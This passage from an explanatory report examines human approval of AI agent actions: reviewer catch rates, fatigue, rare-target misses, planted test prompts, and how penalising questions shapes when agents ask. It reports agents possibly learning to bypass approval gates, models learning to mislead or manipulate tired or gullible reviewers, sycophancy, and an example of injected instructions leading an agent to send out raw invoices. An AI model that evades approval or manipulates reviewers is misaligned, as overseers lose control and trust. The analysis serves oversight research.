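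The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group, and on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when the alert would have appeared in the comparison group. Clinicians therefore reordered the drug about half as often with the hard stop, 42.8% of the time compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar write that the hard stop made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

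The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold such a promising alert from the comparison group. After about six of the planned seven months, the board stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it as prevention. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says none of the four came to harm. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists.

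Only 52 patients in the hard-stop group had orders that triggered an alert. If all four delays were among these patients, the alert delayed treatment for about one in 13. The researchers' measure of success could also hide such delays, because a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success. The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays, since it offered an override for urgent need of the antibiotic but told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first.

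The trial shows that a hard stop can change behaviour a great deal and still need a better override. Strom and Schinnar say it remains unclear whether the stop did more harm than good, because finding out how much harm the drug combination caused would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

Keeping hard stops rare may make people more willing to accept them. TechTarget reports that one study in the review by Powers and colleagues attributed clinicians' acceptance to how rarely the alerts appeared. But rarity didn't prevent the delays in Philadelphia, where the alert appeared about once a day across all 985 clinicians.

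How much of this applies to an agent depends on what happens while it waits. Leaving a snapshot in place for three days only takes up disk space, but waiting three days could be disastrous if the agent has found a thief using a stolen password. Tang and colleagues' model allows for such cases because its severe-risk bound can rule out silence as well as action. However, asking helps only if someone answers in time.

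A company that protects an action therefore needs someone on call who can approve it, and should record how long requests wait and what problems the delays cause. Where waiting is itself dangerous, the company can give narrow consent in advance. For instance, it might let the agent suspend a compromised account for an hour but still require a person's approval to delete it.

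## Do people check more carefully when they are asked less often?

A protected list puts the important requests in front of the right person, but she still has to read them carefully. Most plans for reducing interruptions assume that she will if she gets fewer pointless requests.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that people check more carefully when they are asked less often. People do seem to check less carefully as prompts accumulate, but they check poorly from the start. In the one experiment that comes close to testing fewer prompts, people who answered fewer did not refuse more of the actions they should have refused. The information in a request seems to matter at least as much as the number of requests before it.

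### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported its test of human reviewers on August 7, 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

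The testers rejected the command 143 times, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
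| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers rejected only 5% of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If every command had needed to pass both the classifier and a tester, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. A reviewer who paid as little attention as these testers would therefore add almost nothing as a second check.

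The artificial setting makes it hard to know how far to trust the 13.6%. Testers had no databases of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that the environment was safe, so approving everything was a sensible way to finish a paid task. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than they would at work.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default, because a low human catch rate made the new default look better. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Nobody independent has repeated the test.

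Testers showed signs of fatigue. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even if fatigue caused the whole drop, a reviewer who never tired would catch only about 12 more dangerous commands in every 100 than a tired one, and would still miss about 83.

Fatigue may not have caused all of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

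The study also didn't include anyone who was asked only rarely. A tester on her fifth prompt was fresh, but she was working through a stream of prompts and could expect more. An engineer who gets one request a week might read it closely because it is unusual, but she might also have forgotten what the agent was doing, as Bainbridge feared for operators who had to take over from a machine without warning.

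### Ten requests instead of eighteen

A closer test comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment in which some participants wrote rules for an agent in advance and others worked with an automated reviewer. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

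One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model let eight of the necessary actions through and left participants to decide on the other ten, which included all seven that overreached. Participants were randomly assigned to these two groups, so the comparison is fair.

| | Asked about all 18 actions | Asked about 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
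| Average time spent on all requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Average time per request | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |

People who got fewer requests approved slightly more of the actions they should have refused. This was true for six of the seven actions. The exception was an unrequested phone call to the airport, which most people in both groups allowed. The paper doesn't test the difference in approval rates, and chance could easily explain it. Still, there is no sign that getting fewer requests made people stricter.

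People spent four seconds longer on each request but didn't refuse more. The extra time may not reflect greater care, because the model had removed only necessary actions, which were probably the quickest to approve.

Participants who wrote their own rules answered about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They saw an action only if they had set its category to "ask", and anyone who felt strongly enough to choose "never" had already blocked it without a prompt. The approval rate therefore should not be attributed to the smaller number of prompts.

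This experiment tested a modest cut in requests over about 11 minutes, and 18 requests are too few to exhaust anyone. The money and messages were also imaginary. A cut from 200 requests a day to five might have a different effect, but nobody has tested one. Participants in every group reported feeling in control, so asking users how well they think their agent is supervised wouldn't reveal the problem.

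### Harm in real sessions

Evidence from real work would be better, but Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions can't show whether people check more carefully when they are asked less often. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones, and Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

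Differences in flagging alone could produce that gap. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions each include ten with serious harm. If the systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, even though the two modes are equally safe. The actual sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

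Even a perfect comparison of this kind would show how people compare with a classifier, not whether people who see five prompts check better than people who see fifty. Anthropic doesn't break down the manual sessions by the number of prompts.

### What the request shows

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve.

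The two figures can't establish that content matters more than frequency. A plan describes what the agent intends, while a prompt shows a line of code, but plans are presumably also rarer than permission prompts. Users also often have reasons unrelated to danger for rejecting a plan, such as preferring a different design.

A plan also gives the user more to object to. If she had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, she would reject 39% of 16-step plans. The higher rate could therefore arise even if she checked each step no more carefully. The rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but not how well they spot a dangerous action.

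A better test varies the content of the requests and keeps their number fixed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Six were legitimate and six broke a restriction the user had set.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only the final request cannot tell that it is forbidden, even if she is rarely interrupted.

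Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 people a different version of the request.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
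| The same facts, organised to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers better information cut their approvals of forbidden requests from 66 of 120 to 29 of 120, with no change in how often they were asked. Most of the reduction came from providing the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, with an estimated reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but a plausible range from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4.

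These results have limits too. The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Half of the requests were bad, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The best version of the request didn't help with violations that depended on several steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the summary. The summaries were correct, and a confident but wrong one might mislead people more than a bare prompt does.

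Still, the experiment fits what users report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyses file damage, attributes users' "always allow" choices to the combination of too many prompts and too little information. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through prompts that looked familiar. Users may approve a harmful deletion partly because the request looks exactly like the harmless ones before it.

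Fuller requests take more time and effort to answer, which is a good reason to send fewer of them. People needed twice as long for the best version as for the bare description, or about 55 minutes per hundred requests instead of 27, and rated it as much more demanding. A company that halves the number of requests could therefore explain each one properly in about the same total time. On this evidence, the benefit comes from spending the saved time on better requests, and a company that only cuts the number may not get it.

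### A model of a reviewer who tires

The most explicit argument for asking less is a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). The paper compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Turan argues that the reviewer who gets five reads each one carefully, while the reviewer who gets five hundred is just clicking "Approve" by the three-hundredth, even though most people would call the second system safer.

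In the simulation, a program called a guard gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score. Actions above a threshold go to a person and the rest run without review. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of requests she has received and *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. She then loses two percentage points with each further request, so she catches 60% at the 45th. From the 65th onwards she stays at 20%.

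Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions run unseen, and lowering it tires the reviewer. The safest setting lies in between.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

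Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the study had no human participants. He decided himself which actions to label dangerous, and others would classify them differently. He also acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a reviewer starts out perfect.

Turan's model of the reviewer is very optimistic compared with the results from Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous actions when fresh. Turan's reviewer catches more than that even when completely exhausted. If no reviewer ever does better than 17%, at least 83% of dangerous actions get through at any threshold.

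The gain from asking less also shrinks. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 25 requests, then declines steadily to 5% over the next 40 and stays there. If she sees all 125 actions, with the 83 dangerous ones spread evenly among them, she catches about 9% of the dangerous ones. If a perfect guard sends her only those 83, she catches about 11%. With a reviewer like this, a company would gain far more by raising her initial 17% catch rate than by adjusting how often the guard asks.

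Turan's case for asking less is stronger when an attacker tries to tire the reviewer, for example by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sends 26% resists the attack until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. The exact numbers again assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but even without that assumption, an attacker can't tire a reviewer with requests that never reach her.

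### When dangerous requests are rare

People who search for something that seldom appears miss it more often, even when they are not overworked. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which reports these figures, lists later studies that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms. Professionals are affected too, with miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

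The important factor in this research is the share of items that contain a target, not the number of items. Cutting requests can raise that share. In the earlier example of an agent with 100 requests, removing 90 routine ones raised the share of dangerous requests from 5% to 50%, which should make the dangerous ones easier for a reviewer to catch.

Dangerous requests are probably much rarer with a real agent. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer removes 90% of the harmless ones, about one in 101 of those left is dangerous. That is still rare, and participants missed 30% of targets that were this rare.

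This also suggests that the more encouraging experiments are too optimistic, because bad requests were common in them. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were bad, as were between 39% and 70% of those in the comparison of 18 requests with ten. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session and had by far the lowest catch rate. Research on rare targets would lead us to expect this pattern, but the studies differ in many other ways, so rarity may not be the reason.

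Reading a command is not much like searching a picture for a weapon, so the percentages don't carry over directly. The cause of the effect may be more useful than its size. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each looked for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

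People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. After Dewis and colleagues accounted for this, the rarity of the target explained little more. They still think rarity has some direct effect, and they measured mind wandering without manipulating it, so mind wandering may not have caused all of the misses.

If boredom is the main cause, asking less often might help, because it removes the long run of harmless requests during which a reviewer's mind drifts. But an engineer who gets one request a day will almost always be thinking about something else when it arrives, and the experiment can't show how quickly she would turn her full attention to it.

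A little evidence from real work comes from medicine. In the Philadelphia trial of a nearly hard stop, the alert's effect faded over the months, even though at least four in five of the clinicians never saw it. Those clinicians can hardly have grown tired of this alert, though they may have been tired of others.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make people search more thoroughly, several of which had disappointing results. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which suggests that a compulsory delay may not be enough to make people check approval prompts carefully. Showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't help. Rewards have worked better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately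 when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but rarity affected performance more than reward did.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. It returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was the target. A reviewer might likewise identify the riskiest step in an agent's plan and still approve it.

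### Planting dangers on purpose

Because real threats are rare, airports rely partly on showing screeners fake ones. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Supervisors track each screener's results, and anyone whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's study was the same kind of seeded test.

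Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did this once normally and once with 50 extra searches, which contained a T either every time or half the time. The program showed students the right answer after each extra search. With the extra searches, students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In earlier work, bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but led to more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

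In a second experiment, the benefit applied only to the kind of target that was planted. Students looked for either a T or an O, and when every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. A third experiment used eye tracking to find out why. The share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%. Students looked sooner at items that resembled the target planted most often, but they didn't inspect more items before giving up. A fourth experiment suggests that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

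A company that supervises agents therefore has to plant test requests for every kind of danger it cares about. If it plants only deletion requests, its reviewers may learn to look for deletions and still approve an upload of customer data. The tests also can't cover dangers that nobody at the company has thought of.

Planted requests also add interruptions. When all 50 extra searches contained a target, they raised the share of displays with one from 10% to 25%. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to plant about 330 requests for every 1,000 real ones to reach 25%. Fewer may still help a little, since students in the second experiment improved slightly on a target that appeared in only a fifth of the tests. But nobody has tried this with approvals, or with dangers as rare as those an agent's reviewer is likely to see.

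A company can still use a few planted requests to measure people's attention, even if the requests don't improve it. Mitchell and colleagues call these requests canaries and suggest that anyone who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. A company can copy Anthropic's safeguard by changing only the text of the prompt, so that approving it runs nothing dangerous.

But a small number of tests gives only a rough measure. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted requests could still be missing up to about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, especially if a planted command has nothing to do with the agent's task.

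A company could use the same method to run the missing experiment. It could randomly assign some reviewers to receive every request and others to receive only the consequential ones, explain the requests equally well to both groups, and plant the same few dangers in both groups' requests. If the reviewers with fewer requests caught no more of the planted dangers than the others did, the company would know that the shorter queue had saved time without making its approvals safer.

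## Does rewarding fewer interruptions also suppress the necessary ones?

A reviewer can only judge the requests an agent makes, and training can change which requests it makes. A developer may reward an agent for asking less in order to reduce unnecessary questions, but the same reward may also stop the agent from asking a question that would have prevented the loss of a database.

Whether rewarding fewer interruptions also suppresses the necessary ones depends largely on how the reward treats a mistake that a question would have prevented. If every mistake carries the same penalty, an agent that maximises its reward will skip most questions about unlikely disasters. Some agents penalised for asking questions have still learned to ask more when their instructions are vague, so penalising questions doesn't have to stop an agent from asking them. But those agents could do little damage, so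 their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do before permanently deleting something.

### A reward that treats every mistake alike

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated household robot to decide when to ask questions. The robot watches a simulated person go about the day, guesses what help they want, and either acts on its guess or asks first. The reward for each decision depends on whether a question was needed and on *c*, the penalty for asking.

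| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| The robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the penalty for asking is 0.2, asking a needed question raises the reward by 1.8, from −1 to 0.8, while asking a needless one lowers it by 1.2, from 1 to −0.2. The robot therefore gains from asking only if it expects fewer than 1.5 needless questions for each needed one, which is a more than 40% chance that the question is needed.

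More generally, if *p* is the chance that the question is needed, asking earns *p* − *c* on average and not asking earns 1 − 2*p*. Asking pays only when

*p* > (1 + *c*) / 3.

Even with no penalty for asking, the threshold would be one in three, because a robot that asks unnecessarily misses the point it would have earned for correctly acting alone.

A 40% threshold may be fine for a robot that sometimes fetches the wrong cup, but it would be a terrible rule for an agent that has found an old database snapshot and estimates a 3% chance that the snapshot is the only backup. Deleting the snapshot without asking would give the agent an average reward of 0.94, while asking would give it −0.17.

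Now suppose the developer raises the penalty for wrongly failing to ask from 1 point to 50. With a penalty of *L*, the threshold is (1 + *c*) / (2 + *L*), which is now about 2.3%, so the agent asks about the snapshot. A developer can therefore penalise questions without suppressing the important ones, provided that the penalty for a mistake grows with the harm and the agent estimates the danger well. An agent that puts the danger at 1% still deletes the snapshot, which is one reason to also protect the worst cases with a hard constraint.

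He and colleagues also trained a version with an explicit penalty for errors. The robot asks when its estimated need to ask exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error, so if an error is penalised 50 times as heavily as a question, the threshold is 2%. This is a better starting point for safety, but the rule uses one error penalty for everything the robot does. An agent that handles both file names and backups would need a different penalty for each.

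PACT's measure for comparing robots has a similar weakness. It divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that asks nothing and is right 95% of the time scores 0.950. If it asked only at the 5% of steps it would have got wrong, and so made no mistakes, it would score just 0.952. If it asked at 6% of steps, even perfect accuracy would score 0.943, which is worse than never asking. A team using this measure would see almost no benefit from questions that prevented every error, however serious those errors were. He et al. suggest that later versions could penalise some questions more than others, but this would still treat all mistakes alike.

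### Why an uncertain agent should want to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent can have a reason to seek human consent even when nobody forces it to. The paper models a robot whose only aim is to do what is good for its owner, but which isn't sure whether she would want it to take a particular action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

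Let *U* be the value of the action to the owner, which may be negative. Acting immediately is worth the expected value of *U*, and switching off is worth zero. If the owner always decides correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so proposing it is worth

E[max(*U*, 0)].

This is at least as high as the value of either other option, and strictly higher whenever the robot thinks *U* could turn out either way.

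Suppose that freeing disk space is worth 1 to the owner, but there is a 3% chance that the deletion destroys her only backup, a loss of 10. Deleting immediately has an expected value of 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. Asking first has an expected value of 0.97, because she would refuse in the bad case. The agent should therefore ask as long as the interruption reduces that value by less than 0.30, which is the expected harm that her answer prevents.

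The argument holds only if the agent is uncertain about what the owner wants. A robot that is sure of *U* has no incentive to defer, even if its estimate is wrong. This matters for agents trained to finish tasks. An agent rewarded only for free disk space may be uncertain whether a deletion will succeed, but it has no reason to be uncertain about what the owner wants, because the owner's wishes don't affect its score.

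The argument also depends on the human deciding well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot has less reason to defer as the human makes more mistakes, and can have none if it is confident and the human is unreliable.

### When the reviewer misses things

The catch rate shows how quickly that reason can disappear. Suppose an agent will otherwise go ahead with an action that has a chance *p* of causing a loss *L*. A reviewer with catch rate *r* prevents an expected loss of *r* × *p* × *L*, so asking her pays only if

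*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, and interrupting a reviewer counts as a loss of 1. If the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions, asking prevents an expected loss of 1.7 and is worthwhile, but at a 5% catch rate it prevents only 0.5 and isn't. The stakes are invented, but the catch rates are roughly those of Anthropic's testers early in a session (17%) and after 50 prompts (5%). An agent optimised to make this trade-off would consult a fresh reviewer but stop as she got tired.

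It doesn't follow that the agent should act alone, because the formula only compares asking with acting unasked. It leaves out the third option in the off-switch game, doing nothing. The table gives the average result of each option when the action, if harmless, is worth either 20 or 5, assuming the reviewer approves every harmless action.

| Option | Harmless action worth 20 | Harmless action worth 5 |
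|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 8.0 | −5.5 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches everything | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 17% | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 5% | 7.5 | −6.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

When the action is worth 20, the agent does slightly better by acting alone than by asking the tired reviewer. When it is worth 5, the action is too risky with either of the weak reviewers, so the agent should not take it. A developer who scores every unfinished task as a failure discourages the agent from skipping the action.

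The agent could also wait and ask a rested person in the morning, which makes sense if leaving a snapshot in place overnight only uses some disk space. The reviewer's catch rate can be improved too. In this example, raising it from 5% to 17% would prevent a further expected loss of 1.2 each time she was asked, while skipping the question saves 1.

### Training on what an intervention can change

An experiment with automated interventions supports the idea that risk is only half of the decision. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing simulated household tasks. A controller watched each agent and could let it continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. The researchers replayed an agent to the same point several times, tried each option from there and recorded the outcome.

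Agents are commonly designed to hand over to an expert whenever they seem likely to fail, but when the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in only 46% of cases. Quitting was better in 48%, mostly because the expert couldn't rescue the task either. The researchers then trained the system to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail, and kept everything else the same. The average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.513 to 0.094. More accurate probabilities of failure wouldn't have helped much, because two cases with the same probability can require different actions.

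In a further test on 300 new tasks, the model GPT-5.4 took over whenever the controller handed a task on.

| Controller | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over when failure seems likely | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of handing over | 35% | 45% |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

This is good evidence that a system can intervene less and do better. The controller received a penalty of 0.05 for each handover, compared with a reward of 1 for success, and it used handovers where they helped.

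It is less clear how much of this applies to human approval. The expert was another model that took over the work, not a person who said yes or no. The penalty for failing a task was also only as large as the reward for completing one, so no failure counted as a disaster. If a developer used the same method with a reviewer who approved nearly everything, the controller would learn that asking her changes very little.

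An agent's next step would depend on its alternatives. In a pilot with only eight starting points, *Calibration Is Not Control* tested a weak intervention, in which the same model tried to repair its own work. Every controller the researchers selected chose to quit. Quitting scored zero and failure scored less than zero, so quitting was better than continuing with poor help. An agent that scores zero for stopping and is not penalised for hidden damage would not have that reason to stop.

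### Being interrupted and choosing to ask

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines a related problem. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward, so it may learn to stay inside even though its owner would rather it fetched the boxes.

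Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this bias. One is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will choose the best actions afterwards. Under suitable conditions, including enough exploration, a Q-learning agent still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Another method, Sarsa, lacks this property because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including those forced by interruptions. They showed that a small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

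These results concern the long run and don't automatically apply to language model training. PACT and PPP (Sun and colleagues' question-training method) both use reinforcement learning methods that learn mainly from the agent's own recent behaviour, so in this respect they are closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning.

Choosing whether to ask is also a different problem from handling interruptions. In the warehouse, the person decides when to interrupt, and the robot should learn as though she never will. To ask well, an agent must instead consider what she might say. An agent that is indifferent to interruption won't learn to resist being stopped, but it won't seek her opinion either.

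The proof is more relevant to mandatory confirmations. Suppose the harness stops an agent at an approval gate, the owner refuses, and the agent earns nothing for the task. After many such episodes, the agent may learn to avoid the gate and look for a way to get the same result that doesn't require approval, much as the robot learned to avoid the rain. A developer could reduce that incentive by not counting refused runs against the agent. But an agent that learned nothing from refusals might keep proposing actions the owner had already refused, such as deleting a particular backup.

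### When approvals become the reward

A penalty on questions directly changes whether an agent asks, and a reward based on approvals can also change how it asks. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which training on tired reviewers' approvals favours requests that are easy to approve without thought, making the person "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

The catch rates from Anthropic's test show how much information the developer could lose. Suppose training gives the agent 1 point for each approved request and nothing for a refused one, and the reviewer approves every harmless request. With a fresh reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous requests, a dangerous request earns 0.83 points on average, 0.17 less than a harmless one. With a tired reviewer who catches 5%, the difference shrinks to 0.05, leaving training with less than a third of the original signal that something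 was wrong. Dangerous requests would also earn more late in a session than early in one. This could happen even if the agent had no concept of tiredness, because it only has to repeat what earned points before.

Researchers have seen parts of this loop outside agent approvals. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human judgement or a substitute for it. People then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. The models are now several generations old, and the participants were checking answers, not authorising actions. But the pressure was the same,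 because training rewarded the models more for looking right to someone with little time.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, a small minority of whom were easy to manipulate. Some models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. If an agent could similarly recognise and manipulate tired reviewers, an average approval rate might hide the manipulation.

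The same kind of pressure has affected a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

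These cases make the loop more believable, but none tests all of it. Nobody in these studies trained an agent on approvals from increasingly tired reviewers and then measured whether the next group caught less.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can keep using approvals in training but should first compare them with an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. A company could, for instance, have a rested colleague examine a sample of approved actions, and could exclude from training any session in which the first reviewer missed a planted danger. Replacing the human ratings with another model's would remove the tired person from training, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it would also remove a source of human correction.

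### Agents that learned to ask more

The best evidence that penalising questions need not suppress the necessary ones comes from PPP. Its agents lost points for questions that users couldn't answer or had to research, yet they learned to ask about every vague software task. On vague research tasks, the share in which they asked at least one question rose from 51% to 85%.

Sun and colleagues also found that the average number of questions per session on the software task rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 during training. Questions the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then declined, while those that needed research stayed rare. The agent seems to have learned first that asking was useful and later which questions were worth asking.

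The habit also carried over to harder work. When the same agent had to repair software, not just find the faulty part, its questions per session rose from about 0.1 to 1.8, and the share of vague tasks it completed rose from 29% to about 36%. Its success rate on precisely described repairs fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

The agent kept asking because not asking lowered its score. Without asking questions, agents trained on vague instructions scored 44 out of 100 at finding the faulty code, while agents trained on precise ones scored 65. If a perfect score adds 1 to the reward, closing that gap of about 20 points adds about 0.2. An answer that closed more than half the gap would outweigh a 0.1 penalty for asking, but closing all of it wouldn't outweigh a 0.5 penalty.

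An unauthorised deletion is different because the harm often doesn't appear in the task score. When it doesn't, asking about a backup only reduces the agent's reward, so the training that led PPP's agents to ask questions would discourage this one.

PACT's robots generally gave better help when they could ask questions, and some of the versions that asked least did worse because they acted on poor guesses. The two most successful trained versions often asked many questions at first and fewer as they learned about the person. A good assistant should do this with preferences, but it could be dangerous with consent, because an agent that has learned to predict an owner's approvals may stop asking just before a deletion she would have refused.

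None of these experiments tests whether penalising questions makes an agent less likely to seek permission before an irreversible action. PPP and PACT penalised questions, but their agents could not destroy anything irreplaceable. The tests by Anthropic and OpenAI included dangerous actions, but they measured whether a reviewer stopped the action, not how a penalty affected asking. The central worry, that such penalties also suppress necessary requests, is therefore a reasonable prediction from how these rewards work, not an observed result.

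A developer could test quite cheaply whether rewarding fewer interruptions also suppresses the necessary ones. She would train several copies of one model with different penalties on questions, then give them work in an isolated copy of a company's systems that includes a few irreversible actions not covered by any written rule. The main measure would be how many times each copy asks before taking those actions, counted separately from its other questions. She should also include cases where the damage doesn't affect the task score, because the agent then has the least incentive to ask.

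### Judging an interruption by whether the task gets done

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to interrupt it. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, HiSentinel, a small model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before it runs. HiSentinel can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause the agent and ask a person for missing information or permission.

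HiSentinel has to decide before anyone knows how the proposed action will turn out, so Zhao and colleagues first trained a larger model with access to what happened next in recorded sessions. They then used its judgements to help train HiSentinel, which receives only the session so far and the proposed action.

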